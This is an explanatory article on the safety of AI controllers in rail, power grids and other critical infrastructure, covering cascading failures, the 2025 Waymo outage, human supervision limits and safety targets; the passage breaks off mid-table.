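European rules that took effect in 2023 let railways deploy automatic driving to a common specification. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes a further specification for higher grades of automation, which adds a component to emulate the driver's perception. A specification defines what manufacturers should build, but it doesn't prove that a particular neural network will detect a child at dusk.

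Germany's safe.trAIn project, led by Siemens Mobility, began work on that proof in 2022. Its partners developed methods for testing a learned obstacle detector and for arguing to a regulator that a driverless regional train could rely on it. These methods and the project's demonstrations are steps towards approval for passenger service. As of late 2026, no main-line railway appears to carry passengers on trains that rely on a learned detector instead of a driver.

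Freight has gone further where few people live near the tracks. The mining company Rio Tinto made its first driverless delivery of iron ore in the Pilbara region of Western Australia in July 2018, and now routinely runs its ore trains without drivers. Staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The trains rely mainly on signalling and automatic braking, and cameras let staff watch the level crossings. In May 2024, one of the trains hit stationary wagons and derailed, but nobody was injured. The operation shows that heavy trains can run long distances without drivers, but a remote private railway provides little evidence of how well a detector would cope with commuters and crowded level crossings.

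### AI that reschedules traffic

Railways may use machine-learning software in the control room before they use it in the driver's cab. When a train breaks down, dispatchers have to decide which trains wait, which change platform and which take another route. Mussi and colleagues, some of whom work for the Swiss and German railways, note that dispatchers may have to make these decisions within minutes and that the decisions can affect traffic across the whole network. They describe two possible arrangements. In one, the AI detects problems, chooses a new plan and carries it out, while supervisors adjust its priorities. In the other, dispatchers and the AI propose and check plans together.

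These are proposals, and results so far are modest. Since 2019, the Swiss railway SBB has run open contests in Flatland, a simplified simulator where programs steer many trains through a shared network. In the 2020 contest, conventional planning software beat the reinforcement-learning entries. Deutsche Bahn has used AI to advise dispatchers on some suburban networks, including Stuttgart's, but the dispatchers still make the decisions.

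Even a fully automatic rescheduler would not have to be trusted to keep trains apart. If it sent two trains towards each other on a single track, the interlocking would block the second route. The trains might hold each other up for an hour, but they wouldn't collide. A bad plan could still leave a crowded train standing in a tunnel.

### When stopping is dangerous

A train that catches fire in a tunnel should usually continue to the next station, where people can get out and firefighters can get in. If the train brakes automatically as soon as a fire alarm sounds, passengers may have to walk through smoke. Once at the station, the train must still be able to open its doors or leave. In 2003, an arsonist set fire to an underground train at a station in Daegu, South Korea. Another train pulled in beside it and lost power before it could leave, and many of its doors stayed shut. The fire killed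 192 people, most of them on the second train.

Heat can make an ordinary breakdown dangerous. A person at rest gives off roughly 100 watts, so 1,000 passengers heat a train as much as fifty 2-kilowatt room heaters. If the train has lost power, the air conditioning may have stopped too.

Passengers don't always wait for help when a train stops in a tunnel. A presentation by STRMTG, the French state body for the safety of guided transport, describes people pulling the alarm handle to unlock the doors after 10 or 15 minutes. UITP has collected its members' experience of such unassisted evacuations from driverless metros. Once people are on the track, controllers have to stop other trains and cut the power to any live rail, which can strand more passengers and prompt them to leave too.

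Without staff on board, the operator has to manage all this through loudspeakers, intercoms and cameras until someone arrives. Researchers rehearsed part of this in Lyon in October 2019, when 80 volunteers had to evacuate on their own from a train stopped midway through a 700-metre tunnel, according to *Full-Scale U-THREAT Exercise in the Lyon Metro* in the journal *tunnel*. Control software can reduce the need for such evacuations by holding each train at a station until the tunnel is clear all the way to the next platform, but the line then carries fewer trains an hour.

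## Why does an AI error do more harm when lives depend on the system?

An AI error does more harm in critical infrastructure mainly because it can spread to many people before anyone corrects it. A shop with a wrong sales forecast is left with some unsold stock and changes its next order. But if a grid controller makes an error of the same size, other equipment may react within seconds, and people who depend on the power may die before it comes back.

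Much of this is true of any error, whether it comes from a person, a written rule or a neural network. But some of the problems are probably worse for learned systems, because copies of a model share its flaws, training data contains few emergencies, and a wrong output can look normal.

### Errors that spread faster than people can correct them

In a cascade, each failure can cause others. Suppose that each one causes *m* further failures on average. As long as *m* is below 1, the expected total is:

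total failures = 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

If each failure causes an average of *m* more, one initial failure leads to two in total when *m* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. Real grids are more complicated, but this simple model shows why the same error can be trivial on one day and disastrous on another. Software that saves money by running lines closer to their limits might raise *m* from 0.5 to 0.9, and nobody would notice until something failed.

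People can limit the damage if they have time to stop a chain of failures early. In Ohio in 2003 they had almost two hours, but the last stage of the Iberian blackout took less than half a minute.

Cascades also spread between sectors. A power cut can stop water pumps, traffic lights and phone masts, which is why Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as hubs from which failures escalate. AI that helps run infrastructure also depends on it, because, as Pendleton and colleagues point out, AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid company runs its restoration software in a distant data centre. In a blackout, the data centre can run on diesel generators, but the network equipment between it and the substations may have only a few hours of battery power. If restoration takes longer than the batteries last, the company can lose access to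 the software it needs to restore power. It can reduce this risk by keeping a local copy and training staff to work without the software.

### One flaw in a thousand controllers

Suppose 1,000 substations use the same learned controller, and each controller has a 0.001 probability of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a day, whether the controllers fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, there will usually be only a few failures on any day, but if they always fail together, all 1,000 will fail on the same day about once every 1,000 days.

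| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 a day | 1 a day |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more fail on the same day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 3 years |
| All 1,000 fail on the same day | Practically never | About once in 3 years |

A utility with enough spare equipment to cover ten failures would be safe in the first case, but in the second it would have no trouble for years and then lose every controller at once. The utility can't tell which case it is in from an average failure rate or a few years without failures.

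Real systems fall between these extremes. The beta factor is the share of failures that come from a common cause. If only 1% of each controller's failures came from a flaw that hit all of them together, all 1,000 would still fail about once every 270 years, far more often than ten independent failures would coincide.

Rule-based software has this problem too, as the UK's 2023 flight-planning failure showed, but flaws in such software are usually easier to find and correct. Buying controllers from several suppliers helps, but less than it seems if the suppliers trained their models on the same data.

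A company can correct all identical copies of an AI with one update, which is much quicker than retraining a thousand people, but a bad update would reach every copy just as quickly.

### When should a machine stop if it is unsure?

A protection system can be wrong in two ways. It can act when there is no danger (a false action), or fail to act when there is (a miss). If *p* is the probability of danger, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false action, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is better when:

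*p* > cost of a false action / (cost of a false action + cost of a miss)

Suppose a train hitting an obstacle would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. To minimize expected harm, the train should brake whenever the chance of an obstacle ahead is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Near that threshold, nearly all of its stops will be unnecessary.

Now suppose the protection system would disconnect a city from the grid. A miss still counts as 1,000 units of harm, but an unnecessary blackout counts as 500. The threshold rises to 500/1,500, or 33%, so the system should wait until the danger is at least that likely. Stopping when unsure is therefore a better rule for a train than for a grid.

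The formula simplifies by assuming that acting always removes the danger and that a justified action does no harm. Cutting off a city does harm even when it prevents something worse. The system also needs an accurate estimate of *p*, and neural networks are often overconfident. If a train's obstacle detector estimates the probability of danger at 0.05% when it is really 1%, the train will keep going when it should brake.

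The harm from a false action also varies. It is greater for a train in a burning tunnel than for one on open track, and it can rise steeply when many machines stop at once.

### San Francisco, December 2025

That happened to San Francisco's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stood at intersections with hazard lights flashing.

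The taxis' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software sometimes also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to a state regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Few problems occurred in the first hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and the company suspended service at about 5:55. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases.

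*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That appears to be the number of stops rather than vehicles, and one car can stop several times. More seriously, the agency reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

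A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 35 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 50 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block traffic, which can cause more stops.

For a single taxi, waiting for confirmation was a sensible precaution that had little downside. Waymo introduced the rule when it had fewer cars, and says it worked in smaller outages. But the power cut affected hundreds of cars at once, so their requests were no longer independent. Some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, suggests this is hard to resolve if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately rather than as part of a larger system.

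The power cut also weakened the cars' backup, the remote staff they reach over a wireless connection. It knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In a Reuters article published by Cyprus Mail as *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The engineer Philip Koopman told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

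Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes should help in the next power cut, but other unusual conditions have also caused trouble. The mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, California ordered the company off its freeways after incidents in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The same week, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

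### Emergencies that are missing from the data

Distribution shift, the gap between training conditions and real ones, is likely to be widest in emergencies, when people need the system most. Sharma and Pursiainen write that an automated system without adequate rules for a situation may do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

An average test score can hide this weakness. Suppose a model makes the wrong decision in 0.1% of normal hours but in 30% of emergency hours, and that one hour in a thousand is an emergency. Its overall error rate is:

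0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 30% ≈ 0.13%

That rate looks almost as good as 0.1%, even though the model fails in nearly a third of emergencies. A utility would have to measure performance in emergencies separately, and it may have only a handful of real ones to test on.

People also make mistakes in a new kind of emergency, especially under stress, but they can sometimes work out from general knowledge that the usual procedure doesn't apply. An operator who hears that a river has flooded the pumping station will probably stop trusting its sensors, even if the station has never flooded before. A model that receives only the sensor readings lacks that information.

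Silent errors add to the danger. A model's output can remain plausible while it drifts away from reality, so no alarm goes off, as Anna Corsaro argues in HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. Her article is an opinion piece and does not measure how often this happens, but the effect on harm is easy to calculate:

people exposed = people exposed per hour × hours until someone notices

If a dosing error sends unsafe water to 500 new people an hour, an alarm after 10 minutes limits the number affected to about 80. If staff discover the error through a laboratory test three days later, 36,000 people will have received the water. A less accurate model could therefore be safer than a more accurate one if its errors are easier to notice.

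### RAND's simulations of AI on a grid

Several AI systems can also do harm together even if each performs well alone. To study this, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a grid on which some operators had AI and others did not. They describe the results in the working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025).

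The simulation is a game with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. Load aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, decide how much to consume and earn money from it. All of them lose points when production and consumption don't match. At each step the program picks one operator at random, which may change its decision while the others keep theirs. It usually makes the choice that pays best but occasionally makes a bad one, with a probability that depends on the payoff:

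probability of an action = exp(*T* × its payoff) / sum of exp(*T* × payoff) over all available actions

A higher *T* makes bad choices rarer. The program also cuts some operators off from the network at random, and they can't change their decisions until they reconnect.

In the main experiment, operators with AI could choose any possible amount of power, while those without it could choose only amounts close to their current one. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each kind and ran each version 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time. They measured the operators' combined payoff, whose best possible value was near zero.

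With one AI operator of each kind, the score rose slowly towards the best value and stayed there. With a few more, it got there faster and was still fairly stable. (The paper gives the number as three in one place and six in another.) With more operators still, the score rose even faster, but more and more runs then fell towards a much worse score of about −4.5 million, and no run that reached it recovered.

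The cause was the longer list of options. Suppose a generator is producing 100 megawatts. If it can change its output by only 10 megawatts at a time, a bad choice is small enough for the next operator to offset. If it can jump to 500 megawatts, the others may be unable to compensate, and another bad choice may follow. Operators without AI acted as a buffer because their mistakes were small. In its public summary, RAND gives a different explanation, that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model doesn't include such confusion.

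The researchers also gave AI operators faster decisions, more reliable connections or a greater tendency to pick the best option, but none of these changes caused a similar collapse. When they limited AI operators to small changes as well, the score settled at about −970,000. That was much better than −4.5 million, but far worse than the roughly −15,000 that the grid reached with only a few AI operators. The limits therefore had a drawback, which a less strict limit might reduce.

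These results don't show that a mixture of AI and non-AI operators is worse than AI everywhere, because many runs also collapsed in the researchers' baseline, where every operator could choose freely. The simulation also has no overloaded lines, failed substations or cascades, so a low score does not mean a blackout. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they had started from, and the paper has not been formally peer reviewed. They also did not train any AI. An "AI operator" here is a player with more options, so the experiment is better evidence about large, sudden changes than about neural networks. It gives some support to limiting how far any one controller can move in a single step.

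### Who should lose power when there isn't enough?

Load shedding is partly a choice about who bears the risk, although engineers usually describe it as a matter of megawatts. Two districts may each use 50 megawatts, one for offices and the other for nursing homes and badly insulated flats. Disconnecting either district would help the grid equally, but cutting power to the nursing homes and flats is more likely to kill someone.

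If the shortage lasts for hours, the utility also has to decide whether to rotate the outages. Suppose it has to keep 3 of its 30 districts switched off for 30 hours. It could switch off the same three throughout, or rotate so that each district loses power for three hours. Both options total 90 district-hours. But if home oxygen equipment has a four-hour battery, rotation might prevent every death among the people who use it, while keeping the same three districts off would put many of them in danger.

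Utilities can't always rotate outages. Automatic relays work from fixed lists of districts. In Texas in February 2021, utilities had to cut so much power, and spare so many lines serving hospitals and other critical customers, that they couldn't rotate the outages properly. Some homes had no electricity for days in freezing weather. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm.

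A utility that has to cut power to some customers can choose them by several defensible principles. Rotating the outages treats everyone alike. Protecting people who depend on medical equipment probably saves more lives, but it means longer outages for other customers. Cutting off whoever loses the least money limits the economic damage, but it tends to favour rich districts, because their customers can pay more to avoid an outage. It also matters that the utility cuts people off deliberately. Some philosophers hold that this needs a stronger justification than failing to prevent a blackout, though the same people would also lose power if the whole grid collapsed.

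A learned system would have to get one of these principles, or a mixture of them, from the penalties in its reward. If the reward counts only megawatts and money, the software may keep choosing the district that is cheapest to disconnect, even if nobody intended that. RAND raises a similar concern that AI might divert power from older, less efficient homes to improve the grid's performance. But software could also track medical needs and past outages across thousands of streets, which a dispatcher can't do in an emergency. A utility could use it to share the risk more fairly than today's fixed lists do, if people had first decided what counts as fair.

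### The cost of keeping AI out

Deaths are irreversible, unlike most other losses. An online shop can try a new model on 1% of its customers and go back to the old one if sales fall. A water company can also go back to its old controller, but that won't help anyone the new one has poisoned. Lower water bills can't compensate the people who died either, even if the company saves enough to pay their families.

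The finality of death is a reason for caution, but it doesn't always favour keeping people in charge, because human error also kills. At Walkerton, staff invented chlorine readings for years, and an automatic monitor would have prevented the outbreak. Automatic train protection and aircraft collision avoidance have saved lives by acting when people made mistakes or reacted too slowly, so delaying a better system can also lead to deaths.

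Learned systems may bring similar benefits. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, according to KQED, but that figure doesn't count ambulance delays. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency services and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. On the grid, in RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Larger reserves make load shedding less likely, so this kind of AI could save lives without controlling any high-voltage equipment.

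Suppose human operators of some system cause 10 deaths a year, and an AI controller would cause 4. Each year of delay then leads to 6 more deaths. But suppose the AI also has a shared flaw with a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people. That adds 10 expected deaths a year, for a total of 14, which makes the AI the worse choice. There is a 95% chance that the flaw would not appear during a five-year trial, in which case the AI would cause 4 deaths a year and look clearly better than the human operators.

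Human organisations can have rare disasters too, so a fair comparison has to count them for both humans and AI. It should also include other options, such as an AI controller with hard limits, or AI that only advises. If a simple limit on the controller prevented the rare disaster and kept most of the benefit, nobody would have to choose between 10 deaths and 14.

### Has a learned system caused a death or a blackout?

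As of December 2026, no official investigation appears to have attributed a death or a blackout in electricity, water, air traffic control or rail to a machine-learning system. This can't be certain, because there is no complete public register of such cases. The Iberian blackout, the Taum Sauk flood, the 737 MAX crashes and the Washington train collision all involved rule-based equipment, human decisions or both. Pendleton and colleagues, who want urgent action on AI in infrastructure, also described the failure of a utility's AI control system as something that might happen.

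This record is weak evidence of safety, because few learned systems have controlled anything dangerous in these sectors, and most of those have done so for only a few years. A learned system could also contribute to an accident without being named in the official cause. If its poor forecast left a grid with too little reserve and a power station then failed, investigators might reasonably blame the power station.

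Investigators also tend to name people and organisations, rather than software, as the cause of an accident. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of her and had not been designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. But it gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. NERC similarly rejected the failed alarm program as a cause of the 2003 blackout. If investigators of power, water and rail accidents do the same, official records could attribute no deaths to AI even after it has contributed to some.

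## Can a person supervise a machine that acts in seconds?

A person can rarely correct a machine's mistake if the harm follows within seconds. Supervision works better when there are minutes or hours to spare, but the supervisor still has to notice the mistake, understand it and know what to do instead, and automation tends to make all three harder.

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people. The operator of a mostly automatic plant therefore watches it run and has to take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems, which seldom need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on training.

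She also doubts that people can check a computer's decisions as it makes them. If engineers chose the computer because it is faster and weighs more factors than a person, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time. A supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Anyone at the pumping station can see that 9 bar is too much for a main that normally runs at 4, but it is much harder to tell whether software picked the best of 512 ways to connect a substation.

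Taking over also requires knowing the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act without that preparation.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat human variability as a fault to remove, even though procedures and automation would rarely work unless people adapted them. This is compatible with Bainbridge's paper, which also found people impressive at solving problems when they had enough time.

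### Attention, trust and practice

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. Twelve times each half hour the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28% in each later half hour.

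Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, writes that nobody can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Her claim is more absolute than his results, since the volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. But they had 24 jumps an hour to look for, while a control-room operator may wait months for a serious fault, and people tend to miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare.

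Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students monitor gauges in a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments showed that it was wrong. Experiments with airline pilots have found similar errors, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result.

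The evidence on lost skill is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still fly by hand and scan their instruments well, even if they rarely practised, but many struggled to work out their position without the map display or to recognise a failed instrument. Bainbridge expected both manual and thinking skills to fade, and this small study supports her mainly on thinking skills.

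A larger study of learned AI, from medicine, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI detector (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of them before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may account for some of the drop.

### Air France 447: more than four minutes

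On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the handover in their 2012 final report:

- **0 seconds:** Ice crystals blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up.
- **46 seconds:** After two brief warnings, the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.
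- **About 1 minute 35 seconds:** The captain returned from his rest break. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- **4 minutes 23 seconds:** The recordings ended as the aircraft hit the sea.

The aircraft was flying normally when the autopilot disconnected. The crew mainly had to keep the nose and engine power steady until the speed readings recovered, which happened within about a minute. But the co-pilots had not been trained to hand-fly at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and the BEA found that the crew never identified the stall.

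The stall warning may have misled the crew. Its software treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced the warning, even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, and it stopped when he raised the nose.

The crew had about four minutes to save the aircraft, but only about 46 seconds to prevent the stall. After that, they had to diagnose the stall and push the nose down firmly while the aircraft fell. The captain arrived with almost three minutes left but had seen none of the events that would have explained the falling altitude.

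### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 left its safety driver far less time to react. According to the NTSB's final report (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and did not determine that the car had to brake or swerve until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

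Uber worried about false alarms and sudden unnecessary braking, so it had programmed the software to wait one second at that point. The driver was supposed to deal with the danger during that second, but the software didn't alert her then. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had looked up from her phone about a second before the car hit Herzberg, and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

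At 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes another 29 metres. To stop in time, the driver therefore needs the alarm about 59 metres away, which is 3 seconds before impact at that speed. An alarm at the first detection would have left more than 2 seconds to spare, but the actual alarm came too late to help.

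The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. It also called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had earlier removed a second employee from the car, leaving one person to watch both the road and the software's messages. Mackworth's results suggest this would have been hard even without a phone to distract her.

### Do operators do better with AI advice?

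A fair test would compare how the operator alone, the AI alone, and the two together perform on the same tasks. Most work on infrastructure published in 2025 and 2026 either describes tools or tests the AI alone.

AI4REALNET is a European Union project that brings together grid, railway and air traffic operators to study AI in control rooms. Its official summary, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, covers the year to September 2025. By then the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for measuring workload and trust. The summary describes how to run the tests but gives no results from operators.

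*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It shows the operator several plans for relieving an overloaded line, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Comparing the plans is meant to keep operators from following the software blindly or ignoring it. This could reduce automation bias, but reading several plans takes longer than reading one.

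German rail dispatchers have had trouble using software's advice when they are busy. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot in six areas of the rail network. The software spends up to 60 seconds calculating a plan, then suggests changes such as letting a fast train overtake a slow one. It relies mainly on mathematical optimisation and uses machine learning only to speed up the search. The dispatcher reads the suggestion in a separate window, finds the trains on the main screen and phones the signaller, who sets the route. Dispatchers therefore leave some suggestions unused, especially when there are many conflicts, which is when the software should help most. The railway plans to put the suggestions on the main screen and let the dispatcher and signaller accept them with a click. The paper doesn't measure whether the advice made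 trains run better.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two Project Bluebird agents working without a human partner. One agent followed expert rules and the other searched for efficient routes by trial and error; neither used machine learning. Instructors from the NATS training college watched each agent handle three half-hour exercises from the exam for new trainees. In January 2025, both agents failed most of the areas assessed. By August, the rule-based agent was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination but still failed on safety.

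In the August test, the agent never let two aircraft get too close, but the instructors counted six cases in which it had not ensured that they would stay apart. Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe even without a follow-up. This habit also matters for supervision, because if an agent breaks down after giving such instructions, a controller has time to work out what is going on. If the agent was relying on a correction it planned to send 20 seconds later, the controller may have only those 20 seconds.

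Advice can also arrive too late to be useful. *AIRHILT* (Garib and Kambhampaty, 2025) describes a simulator for testing assistants that listen to the radio and watch a runway through cameras. In early trials, the assistant gave its first warning after about 7.7 seconds on average, and transcribing speech alone took about 5.9 seconds. If two aircraft were 20 seconds from colliding, the controller would have about 12 seconds left to understand the warning, speak to a pilot and wait for the aircraft to respond.

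Outside infrastructure, people and AI often do worse together than the better of the two does alone. That was the average result across the 106 experiments pooled in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 participants with AI advice got 66% of their answers right, while the AI alone got 70%.

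Few of those participants were trained operators, and most had no process to keep running while they decided. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that adding a person always makes an AI safer. A company would have to measure how well its operators and the AI perform together in its own control room.

### Should the operator have the final say?

The reliability organisation NERC says yes. Its white paper on AI in real-time grid operations says the human operator should have the final input. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024) also calls human oversight crucial. A good reason for this oversight is that operators often know things the software doesn't, such as that a crew is working near a line or that a sensor has been unreliable all week.

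The objection is that approval means little if nobody has time to judge. Mussi and colleagues use a concept called the Last Time To Decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action takes

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:20 unless two power stations change their output, which takes 12 minutes. The operator has to decide by 14:08. If the AI proposes the change at 14:00, the operator has eight minutes to check it. If the AI proposes it at 14:07:50, the operator has 10 seconds and can do little more than press the button, but the record would show human approval in both cases.

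People who share this objection would have humans decide earlier. In the automatic train rescheduling that Mussi and colleagues describe, for example, supervisors would set priorities and delay thresholds. Bainbridge similarly thinks that failures that take only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the possible harm is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

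One weakness of setting limits in advance is that people have to foresee the situations in which the limits will apply. The contaminated well at Walkerton needed more chlorine than a sensible cap might have allowed. Someone still has to be available when the limits turn out to be wrong.

NERC's rule makes sense for decisions that control-room staff make over minutes. It would do harm if a utility applied it to protection relays, which have always acted without human approval, or to events as fast as the last half minute of the Iberian blackout. The table below gives approximate boundaries, based on the accidents above and Bainbridge's distinction between failures that take seconds and those that take minutes.

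| Time from error to harm | Example | What a person can do | Suitable independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few seconds | A short circuit on a power line | Set limits beforehand and study the log afterwards | Acts alone, with separate protection |
| Up to about a minute | Two aircraft about to collide | Carry out one well-practised response to a clear alarm | Acts alone; a veto is only an extra safeguard |
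| Several minutes | An overloaded line | Judge a proposal, if already following the situation | Veto or approval |
| Half an hour or more | A wrong chlorine dose in a large tank | Check other instruments and ask a colleague | Advice or approval |

When a person has time to either veto or approve an action, the choice between the two should depend on what happens if nobody answers. If a line is overheating, doing nothing is dangerous, so it may be better for the software to act unless someone objects. If a repair crew might be touching a line, the software should wait for approval before switching it back on, however long that takes.

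A utility can check whether operators are really reviewing proposals by recording how long they look at each one and how often they refuse one. If they approve everything within three seconds, the system is effectively acting alone. The utility could also include wrong proposals in simulator training. Bainbridge warns against adding artificial failures to the live system, because operators would stop trusting it.

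### When more alarms make supervision worse

People can only deal with so many alarms, so adding more may not stop them from missing faults. In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. In the last 11 minutes before it, two operators received 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm. EEMUA's guide to alarm systems suggests that an operator can manage about ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a disturbance.

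When alarms flood in, each extra one takes time away from the important ones. Operators may silence alarms just to stop the noise, or learn to ignore a type that is usually false. On the Washington Metro, the one circuit that could no longer detect trains went unnoticed among 3,000 alarms a week.

AI could reduce or worsen the flood of alarms that operators face. An anomaly detector that flags every unusual reading adds to it. Choi and colleagues list alarm processing among the possible uses of generative AI on the grid. Software that groups 200 alarms under one probable cause could save the operator several minutes, but if it picks the wrong cause, it may hide the alarms that would have shown the mistake. Operators therefore need to be able to open the original list, and a few critical alarms should bypass the software.

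Bainbridge points out that a good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so it also matters what the alarms measure. Suppose a chlorine pump is wearing out and delivers a little less each day. The controller runs it faster, so the chlorine level stays normal and no alarm sounds until the pump reaches full speed and can't keep up. An alarm on the pump's speed could warn staff days earlier, while they still have time to replace the pump.

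## How can an operator show that an AI controller is safe enough?

To show that an AI controller is safe enough, a grid or water company has to combine several kinds of evidence. It usually also has to show that simpler equipment would prevent harm if the AI failed. Testing alone is not enough, because the strictest safety targets allow so few failures that a convincing test would last thousands of years.

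### How rarely may a controller fail?

The four safety integrity levels (SILs) correspond to failure rates. For a function that works continuously, such as keeping trains apart, the standard IEC 61508 limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. The target for airliners is stricter. Any failure that would cause a catastrophe may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

| Target | At most one dangerous failure in | Failure-free test needed | Time with one unit |
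|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
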